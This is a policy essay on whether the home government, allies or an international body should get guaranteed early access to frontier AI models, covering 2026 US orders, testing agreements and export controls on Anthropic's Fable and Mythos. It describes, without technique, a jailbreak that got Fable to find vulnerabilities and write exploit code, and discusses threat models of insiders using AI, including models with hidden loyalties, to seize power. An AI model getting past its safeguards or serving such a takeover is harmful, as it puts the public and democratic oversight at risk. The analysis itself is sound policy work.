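# Who should get guaranteed access to frontier AI: the home government, its allies or an international body

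## What guaranteed access is and why the choice of recipient matters

Guaranteed access to frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which a law, treaty or contract gives a government or another outside body the right to access the most capable AI models, usually before the public can use them. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States, build such models and use them internally first. A model that a company is using but has not yet released to outsiders is called an internal model.

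The internal stage can last for months. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, developed Claude Sonnet 3.5 between January and March 2024 and released it in June. During the internal stage, only insiders have access to the model, and sometimes only a few of them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern internal models, lists some of these smaller groups: the chief executive, senior executives and board; the executives without the board; or the chief executive alone.

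Proposals for guaranteed access respond to the worry that a small group inside an AI company could hold capabilities that no court, legislature or army can match. Giving a government early access would break the company's monopoly, but it would also give that government a new kind of power. The proposals often don't specify which government would get access. An American developer could owe access to the US government alone, to the US government and its allies, or to a body that many states govern together.

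### The argument against a single holder

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills most useful for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. AI systems fell far short of that when the paper came out in April 2025, but they thought that by 2030 a company could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system around the clock.

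The danger that a small group could use such capabilities to take over a country comes from a gap between those who have them and those who do not. If everyone had them, rival groups could keep one another in check. Davidson and his co-authors expect the gap to open both between AI projects and inside them.

Cost reduces the number of competing projects. An estimate the three cite put the largest training run above a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Governments may also merge projects for security. AI that does AI research could reduce competition the most. Davidson gave a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three ordinary years in the first four months after that research was fully automated. A competitor four months behind would then be about as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT. The three concede in a footnote that there is evidence on the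 other side, though they think it weaker overall. Four groups trained very costly models in the two decades to 2020 and more than twenty did so afterwards, and cheap imitation may be getting easier.

Inside a project, leaders will have more access than ordinary staff because companies will restrict their most dangerous models, and the restrictions will be looser for the people at the top. A chief executive can demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, and a head of state can do so on grounds of national security. Once automation means the company no longer needs researchers to build the next model, it has no practical reason to give them access. The few people who still have access could then conceal what the models can do, since as of April 2025 no rule required companies to publicly disclose the capabilities of their internal models.

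People with a large advantage in AI might be able to use it to seize a state. If their cyber capabilities were far better than anyone else's, they might hack into autonomous military systems. They might also design and build their own weapons, or use AI to produce propaganda, manoeuvre politically and find loopholes in a constitution. They might not need much force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

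This step is the least secure, and Davidson acknowledges the uncertainty. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he said it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could succeed through exclusive access alone than with military robots that obey one person. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on how to install such robots. Without them, the plotters would need something like automated drone factories, and the argument would depend on larger claims about what superintelligent AI can do. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the number "very made up". The argument is a good reason to avoid a single holder, but it does not establish how much security a second or third holder would add.

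Davidson also said in the interview that a company has exclusive access by default because it built the model, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it. A law that guarantees the government early use removes much of that obstacle. It ends the company's monopoly, but it also gives the same capabilities to an executive branch that could also misuse them.

### How widely to share, and what

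Forethought uses a matrix to show the trade-off between coup risk, the danger that a small group seizes power, and proliferation risk, the danger that a capability reaches terrorists or foreign adversaries. Both depend on who can use the capability, and coup risk is very high when there is only one holder. Denying everyone access is safe only if nobody can bypass the guardrails, because anyone who does becomes the single holder. Making the capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but some capabilities, including military research, are too dangerous to publish, and each additional holder creates another way for them to leak.

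The remaining option is to share access with several trusted parties who watch one another: auditors, AI safety institutes, and representatives of both the executive and the legislature. Davidson and his co-authors think companies can make most capabilities public with negligible risk, so the dilemma applies only to the dangerous ones. Their advice for those differs by capability.

| Capability | Who should have it | Conditions and reasons |
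|---|---|---|
| Military | No wide sharing | Several government bodies oversee development and use; companies do no potentially coup-enabling weapons research without government supervision |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, above all in AI companies and the military; others once the most important systems are safe | Several parties monitor defensive work, in case someone exploits a flaw instead of repairing it |
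| AI research | Employees and auditors | Nobody should be able to build hidden loyalties into a model that others cannot detect |
| Strategy | Normally everyone; where public release would do harm, company staff and board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Wide use stops one actor from gaining an overwhelming advantage |

Foreign governments appear in only one row, as a fallback for cases in which full publication would be harmful. Elsewhere in the same work, allied countries have a less definite role. Sharing information with them "where possible" would reduce risk, and ideally they would help oversee a single national AI project if a country set one up.

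This reticence follows from the argument, which concerns a coup inside one country. Giving access to a domestic legislature, an opposition party and an independent auditor can break a monopoly without any foreign recipient. So the case against a single holder supports having several recipients, but showing that any of them should be abroad requires a further premise.

One such premise is that domestic recipients may be less independent than they look. A president who can dismiss the head of a testing office and give orders to an intelligence agency may control both, but he can't give orders to a foreign government. Foreigners would also have a stake in the outcome, because Forethought thinks a coup in the leading AI country could eventually extend its leaders' control over much of the world. The other premise is that defenders abroad have similar needs. Hospitals, banks and ministries in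 many countries run the same software, and there is no obvious reason why the advice to put those who secure critical systems first should apply only at home. But giving a foreign government access also brings risks from its own spies, leaks and ambitions.

### Testing, operational use and custody of the weights

"Access" can mean several very different things, as a model that finds software vulnerabilities shows. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker enter or disable a computer system. Anthropic's Mythos is one such model. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Mythos had identified thousands of serious bugs, some of them decades old. Anthropic warned in 2026 that hackers could use this ability in attacks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

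A government with **testing access** may examine a frontier model for dangers but may not use it for its own work. Its examiners might have the model attack a mock company network, count how often it breaks in, and warn ministers about the result. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, does this testing. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations since 2024, by The Next Web's count, and Tech Policy Press lists five companies with testing agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). After a test, the government knows how dangerous the model is, but its own systems are as exposed as before. Testing can also give the government knowledge it could use, because examiners who find an unknown flaw in real software then know about it, whatever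 the terms of the test.

**Operational access** is permission to use the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* draws a similar distinction within companies, between being allowed to access an internal model and using it productively, which can range from light help with a task to the work of an independent employee. An agency with operational access can run the vulnerability-finder on its own code and fix the flaws it finds, or run it on a foreign ministry's software. Both uses produce a list of flaws, and whether the list is used for repair or attack depends only on the agency's intentions. The National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Mythos in 2026 even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. If the developer still runs the model on its own machines, it can cut the agency off. But it may see little of what the agency does, because government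 contracts often forbid the company to retain any data, as Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out.

With **custody of the weights**, the government holds the model itself. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run it without the developer. If a government runs the vulnerability-finder in its own data centre, no one can cut off its access. Its engineers can also retrain the model, which can remove the refusals the developer built in. If the developer or its home government later wants the model back, it has to rely on the holder's promise to delete every copy. The holder needs chips and staff to run the model and must guard the weights against theft. Unless it is also entitled to later models, it may soon be searching its networks with an outdated tool while attackers use a newer one.

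### Entitlement and favour

Any of these forms of access can be guaranteed or discretionary. Access is guaranteed if the recipient has a right to it under a law, treaty or contract, and discretionary if it lasts only as long as the company, or another state, chooses to give it. The distinction has a practical effect only when someone wants to refuse access.

By that standard, even the American government had few firm guarantees in mid-2026. The leading companies gave CAISI their models voluntarily. A legal analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, found it unlikely that the president could force them into a review system. The obvious law to use was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, but none of its powers clearly covers forcing a company to disclose a model. The executive order President Trump signed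 in June 2026 provides for government vetting of models for up to 30 days before release, but it also describes participation as voluntary.

Washington had much more control over who else could use the models. That same month, according to O'Brien, Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI limited its newest model to customers the administration had approved. The power to block others' access doesn't give the government a right to access of its own, but it can help the government get it, since a company that needs permission to sell has a strong reason to offer early access. That may be why *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, puts "voluntary" in inverted commas.

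The same power works against a foreign government. That government might sign a contract with an American developer that entitles it to operational use of the vulnerability-finder. If the United States then imposes an export control (a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals), the developer must break either the contract or the law of its own country, and it will almost certainly choose the contract. A guarantee to an ally therefore holds only while the home government consents to it, meaning the government of the state where the developer is based and whose law binds it.

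### Three designs and four questions

In a home-only design, only the home government gets early access. American agencies would receive the vulnerability-finder and begin to repair their systems, while a hospital in Manchester that runs the same software would stay exposed. The exclusive window is the time when one recipient has a model and others do not. RUSI reads the June order as a plan for such a window, in which the American government would preview models before every other "trusted partner" and a classified threshold would determine which models are covered.

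An allied design extends early access to selected friendly governments. The United Kingdom is the usual first candidate, partly because its AI Security Institute already has the staff to examine a frontier model. A larger group is the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. With access to the vulnerability-finding model, allied agencies could repair their own systems at the same time as the Americans, and officials outside the president's chain of command would know what the model can do.

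In a multilateral design, a body governed by several states receives the model, holds it or distributes access to it. It might only test the vulnerability-finder and circulate warnings, or it might keep a copy of the weights and search for flaws for its members. It would then have to decide whether to tell one member about a vulnerability in another member's systems, a decision that a national agency never faces.

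Two arrangements can give access to the same recipients and still work quite differently. Four questions help distinguish them.

- **Who grants access?** Until 2026 the developer generally chose its early users. By July, Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.
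- **Who can revoke it?** For a model on the developer's servers, the developer can, and so can any government with legal power over the developer. Once a recipient has the weights, perhaps nobody can.
- **What can the recipient do with it?** A right to test the vulnerability-finder and a right to use it against a rival's networks are hardly the same grant, even if both go to the same government.
- **Whom does the recipient answer to?** An intelligence service answers to its government and, to some degree, to a committee of legislators. An international body answers to its member states, which may disagree about what it is for.

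The European Union's attempt to obtain Mythos shows that a company can offer access and its home government can still try to block it. The Union wanted operational access to defend European networks, and argued that such a tool could not stay under the exclusive control of one American company. Anthropic, which held the model, planned to widen access beyond its first group of partners, but The Next Web reported that the White House opposed the plan. The Union also partly fits both the allied and the international designs. Most of its members are American allies, but 27 states govern it together, and a Brussels agency that received Mythos would have to answer to all of them.

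## How early access for the home government alone works

The United States built its version of the home-only design in 2026 from several separate measures. President Trump signed an executive order in June, and by August officials had turned it into a framework that companies could join. CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. Six companies signed a safety accord with the president in September, and by December members of Congress had made three major legislative proposals. None of the measures in force requires a developer to give the government a model.

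### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump nearly signed a version of the order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text changed little before he signed it. The lobbying firm BGR Group, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order reduced this to 30. The signed order also gives the commerce secretary an advisory role.

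The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the plan for early access in section 3. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The threshold is also secret. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

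The benchmark measures only cyber capability, so the order would not cover a model that was outstanding at persuasion, strategic planning or AI research but poor at hacking. There may be few such models, since the most capable ones tend to be strong in many fields. But the worry that a few insiders could use AI to seize power covers much more than attacks on networks.

A developer can ask officials whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to make critical infrastructure more secure. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but Trump left the details to the officials who would write the framework.

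The 30 days count back from the planned release, so the government may get access well after the company starts using the model internally. Under these rules, the government could have expected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came out in June 2024, in May at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff might already have been using it for weeks. If a company never plans to release a model, the window has no start date. The government therefore gets access before banks, hospitals and foreign states, but after the company's own insiders.

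A clause in Section 3 also bars reading the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), therefore reads the order as encouraging early access without requiring it. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if officials kept a model for 45 days, and a hospital could not use it to demand a place among the trusted partners.

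### The framework and the pressure to join it

Officials completed the framework in August. The companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of its contents. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

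The limits on employees are more relevant to the danger of insiders with exclusive access than anything in the order itself. But they would apply only in the last month before release, and their effect would depend on who kept access. If a company locked out its engineers but not its chief executive, fewer people would know what the model could do, which is close to the situation Davidson and his co-authors fear. The logs would help only if someone independent of the company's leaders read them.

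The order does not mention allies. Axios could not establish whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration handled allies through separate decisions, namely the June export-control directive and a request that developers keep unreleased models from AISI. It had reversed that request by October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

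A voluntary scheme can still be hard to refuse. In June 2026, OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The think tank considers this a formal practice of government approval.

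The White House rejects that description. An official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anonymous sources in the same report expected future releases to require explicit government approval of each partner. OpenAI's case is firmer evidence than their predictions because the company itself announced the request. However, one episode does not show what would happen to a company that refused.

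War on the Rocks, an American publication on security policy, published an argument for replacing this arrangement with a formal body of the kind the order was written to avoid. The argument is partly that when the US government interrupts access unpredictably, developers and foreign governments have more reason to switch to cheap Chinese models. A formal body might make decisions more predictable. But as long as the government's leverage comes from being able to delay a release, it has the least leverage over a company that wants to keep its best model to itself.

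### Testing a model and using it

CAISI's agreements predate the June order and serve a different purpose. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was urging it to, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

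The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, described the testing in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that examiners can measure what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified environments. By May 2026 CAISI had examined leading models that their developers had not yet released.

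This gives CAISI access to models at the internal stage that does not depend on the 30-day clock. The access is partial, because NIST's announcement does not describe a duty to submit every internal model. The June order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's parent agency has only an advisory role in the scheme. The NSA, whose work includes espionage as well as defence, has the power to decide which models the scheme covers.

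This testing does not fix the government's own systems. A CISA engineer looking for flaws in the software that pays federal pensions needs operational access, which section 2 of the order covers.

In the order, Trump told officials to prioritise defending military, intelligence and civilian government systems. He also told CISA to help others obtain security tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". The intended users include government bodies at every level and organisations that run essential services, even small ones such as community banks and rural hospitals. The order therefore provides for operational use well beyond the intelligence services, but it does not entitle anyone to that use.

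Section 2 also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July. When several organisations scan the same widely used program, they may all report the same flaw, or report so many that its maintainers cannot tell which to fix first. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and prioritise repairs. It had already begun collecting and ranking vulnerabilities from many industries when it was announced, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

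It is less clear whether agencies can do such work during the 30-day window. Section 3 refers only to "access", subject to rules on use that have not been published. If the rules permit scanning and not just testing, federal engineers get up to a month to repair their systems before other partners receive the model.

### What the September accord and the bills would add

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, concerns supervision inside the companies. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent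 committee of the board receives the reports.

Since the controls begin during training, they could cover a model the company never releases. An auditor might discover that a chief executive could use such a model unmonitored, which a review just before release would miss. But no layer gives a government agency any access, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

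The proposals in Congress go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The regulator would need to examine the model before approving it, so access for testing would become compulsory in practice. A company could still avoid that check by keeping the model internal.

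The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. This could let them test internal models that developers have no plans to release, although most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. The evaluators' access would be for testing and would not entitle CISA to run the models on federal networks.

| Measure | Must developers give the government access? | Does it reach models a company never releases? | Role for allies |
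|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | No | Developers can consult officials about models under development, but the access window comes before a planned release | None in the order; unclear in the framework |
| CAISI's agreements | Companies choose whether to sign | Possibly; CAISI has tested unreleased models | None in NIST's announcement |
| September accord | No | The controls do, but they include no government access | None in the four layers |
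| MONITOR Act | In practice, for models they want to release | Not through approval before release | None in the provisions above |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators would work inside companies | Probably | None in the provisions above |

### Reasons to go first and reasons to go alone

Supporters of home-only access need one reason for giving the home government a model first and another for giving other governments no early access at all.

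The home government's most obvious advantage is legal authority. American prosecutors can charge an employee who steals a model, American courts can order a search of the developer's offices, and Congress can change the law if it is too weak. Britain has no comparable power over a company in San Francisco, and if a British official misused an American model, a court in California might never be able to try that official. When the only recipient is under the same legal system as the developer, it is much clearer who is responsible if something goes wrong.

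This makes the home government necessary to any arrangement, but it isn't a reason to exclude everyone else. Congress could use the same authority to require a developer to serve an ally. The problem of misuse abroad is a better argument for exclusion, particularly if the recipient would get a copy of the weights. That argument is weaker if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off a foreign agency far more quickly than a court could try anyone. The authority also has limits at home. The Lawfare analysis of the Defense Production Act found no clear power to force a company to disclose a model.

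The American government also has **cleared staff**, people it has vetted to handle secrets. To test whether a model could break into a military network, examiners need to know how that network is built, and they may need to compare the flaws the model finds with those the NSA already knows about. CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies and test in classified settings, whereas a foreign team would need new permissions for much of this work.

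That is a good reason to let only Americans run tests that involve American secrets, but a weaker reason not to share the model itself. British examiners could run the same model on British networks without learning anything about the Pentagon's. Each additional person with access could still leak something, so a defender of home-only access can argue that fewer recipients are safer. But that argument depends on how much risk another recipient adds, not on the skill of American examiners.

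Giving early access to one government is also faster than giving it to several. A company can negotiate one agreement, send one set of engineers and answer one set of questions. If five governments each had 30 days in turn to review a model, its release would be delayed by about five months. Even one government's review has drawbacks. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable. CNBC reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, then warned that America could "bog" itself down while others ignored its rules.

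The delay, however, comes from making recipients wait for one another, and several governments could use a hosted model at the same time. The US government could refuse to let any of them extend the 30 days, and an ally that needed longer would continue its work after release. The need for speed is therefore a reason not to give every government a veto over the release date, and perhaps a reason to let the US government start a little earlier while the others complete their paperwork.

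The argument from **accountability to voters** is that a democratic government has a better claim to a dangerous capability than a company's executives do, and that the home government is the only recipient that answers to the public in the country where the model was built. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can question officials or withhold money. Neither voters nor Congress have similar power over a foreign minister who receives an American model.

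Secrecy weakens the home government's claim to early access. In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), addressed to Trump. They accepted that some details might have to stay confidential, but objected that the government was obtaining priority access, and the power to restrict everyone else's, under rules the public could not read. Without seeing the framework, Congress could not easily write good legislation, and voters could not judge how officials used their power.

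The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if a company cannot earn money from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can demand concessions, and a later one may demand changes to what the model can say. Elections are a slow check on pressure applied in private meetings. The home government's accountability gives it a claim to be among the recipients, provided that it discloses enough for others to hold it to account. That does not justify making the president the only outside recipient, because almost everyone who could contradict his account of a model would then work for him or for a company that needed his approval.

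The best reason for a head start is that the home government can **harden its own systems first**. In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House puts the defence of national security, military and civilian government systems at the centre of the order. The home government has a duty to protect these systems but may be unable to repair them all at once. Publishing a repair can also create danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the flaw that the update removes, and use it against anyone who has not installed the update. A few weeks of private work could let engineers secure the most important networks before repairs are published.

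Allies can still benefit when only the home government has access. Much government software comes from the same few suppliers, so when American agencies use the model to find a flaw and the supplier fixes it, a British ministry receives the fix without using the model itself. If Gold Eagle works quickly and passes on what it finds, allies could get much of the defensive benefit while the number of people with access stays small.

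But suppliers' updates won't repair software that a ministry wrote for itself or a badly configured hospital network. Someone has to examine those systems, and American engineers are unlikely to do it for every ally. Allies would also have to trust Washington to report the flaws it found. The NSA, which advises on the clearinghouse, might prefer to keep a useful flaw secret for its own operations. The White House extended its defensive programme to rural hospitals and community banks because attacks on them matter too, and the same reasoning applies to hospitals in allied cities such as Manchester.

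The case for a head start also ends once American engineers have repaired their most important systems, because keeping the model from an ally no longer helps protect those systems. It may do harm if attackers have obtained a similar model elsewhere, as Kimi K3 suggests they soon could, because the ally would face new attacks without the best tool for defence. A window that ended when the urgent repairs were complete would fit this reasoning better than a fixed 30 days, though agencies would need a deadline to stop them from declaring every repair urgent.

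Another motive, dominance in AI, does support keeping the model at home for longer. In the opening section of the order, Trump says his cybersecurity policy should enhance "our global AI dominance" as well as national security. If the aim is to have a capability that other states lack, sharing it with each additional recipient makes it less valuable. This is a coherent reason for exclusivity, and it would apply to Britain as well as to China. Officials who rely on it have to show that America's advantage over its allies is worth more than the security those allies would gain.

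## How a home government can withhold models from its allies

At the start of June 2026, two of America's closest allies had access to Anthropic models that the public could not use. Britain had testing access, because AISI routinely examined the company's new models before release. Canada gained operational access on 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 participants to roughly 200. The project lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and the Canadian government gained access through its national cyber security centre, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*. Neither ally had a legal right to this access. Over the next four months Washington interrupted allied access twice, first with a legal order and then with a private request.

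### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against use in hacking and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and private testers all tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

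Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. One official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

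From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

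One reason officials gave elsewhere was the jailbreak. Another, which an official gave to Axios, was that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This second reason is the argument for giving a home government a head start, and it would justify excluding allies for a while. The jailbreak is a weaker reason for a ban based on nationality, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one.

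Anthropic also disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the product back on sale, but the tests included rivals' models that anyone could check.

The order covered only foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the ban included foreigners in California. The company therefore switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

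### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which the Commerce Department applies through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). He used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

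Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. It is not obvious that a rule about Russian military intelligence justifies denying a model to a hospital in Manchester.

More fundamentally, Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. When someone in Canada uses Fable, the model stays on a server, and only the user's prompt and the model's answer cross the border. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

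The department applied the "deemed export" rule to foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the rule applies, because a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to compiled software, which the rule does not cover even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

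These objections are much weaker for an ally that wants custody of the weights. The essay accepts that giving someone the weights probably does release technology. The United States therefore has its clearest legal power when a copy leaves the country, but little practical power afterwards. With a hosted model, the law is doubtful, but the developer can obey an order to cut off access within hours.

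### Britain's refused exemption and Canada's lost access

The British government lobbied the White House over the weekend after the directive, with Prime Minister Keir Starmer asking for an exemption for British nationals and companies. An anonymous administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a story headlined *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). An anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The White House mentioned only "an open line of communication with our allies" in a statement quoted by The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

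The official who spoke to the Post said the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for users worldwide. If the safeguards were faulty, repairing them would help everyone, so there was no reason to let British users back first. Officials also indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban globally than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An exemption for Britain would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could not tell which users were British.

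This reasoning is less convincing for a small, identifiable group such as AISI's testers or a government's cyber defenders, because Anthropic would not have had to check the nationality of millions of people to let them in. But the directive covered them too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban included cyber defenders from international partners.

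British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work lost access to it without warning, The Next Web reported. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defence. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, officials discussed giving broader access to "trusted partners", which could have meant countries or companies, but RUSI judged the outcome inconclusive.

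Canada lost more, because its cyber security centre had been using Mythos for defence, though it had gained access only ten days before the directive. Prime Minister Mark Carney avoided blaming anyone but wanted Canada to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued that Canadians had worried about foreign companies holding their data but overlooked the danger of losing access to the best models altogether. In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* (Geist, 2026), he pointed out that Canada shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes and helps defend the continent through NORAD, the two countries' joint air defence command. Neither relationship protected Canada's access,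 because the directive classed Canadian cyber defenders as foreign nationals, just as it did Chinese engineers.

### How access came back

The US government restored access in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter that allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, could use the model. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The British government's cyber defenders still had no access, even though a British engineer at an American bank on the list could now use Mythos 5.

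Fable stayed offline for everyone, and the permission for Mythos was easy to withdraw. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

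Anthropic also committed to expand the US government's early access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to work with government testers, supply computing power for their research and warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued existing work, but after the dispute the US government had more early access than before, while the allies regained access to Fable without any new assurances.

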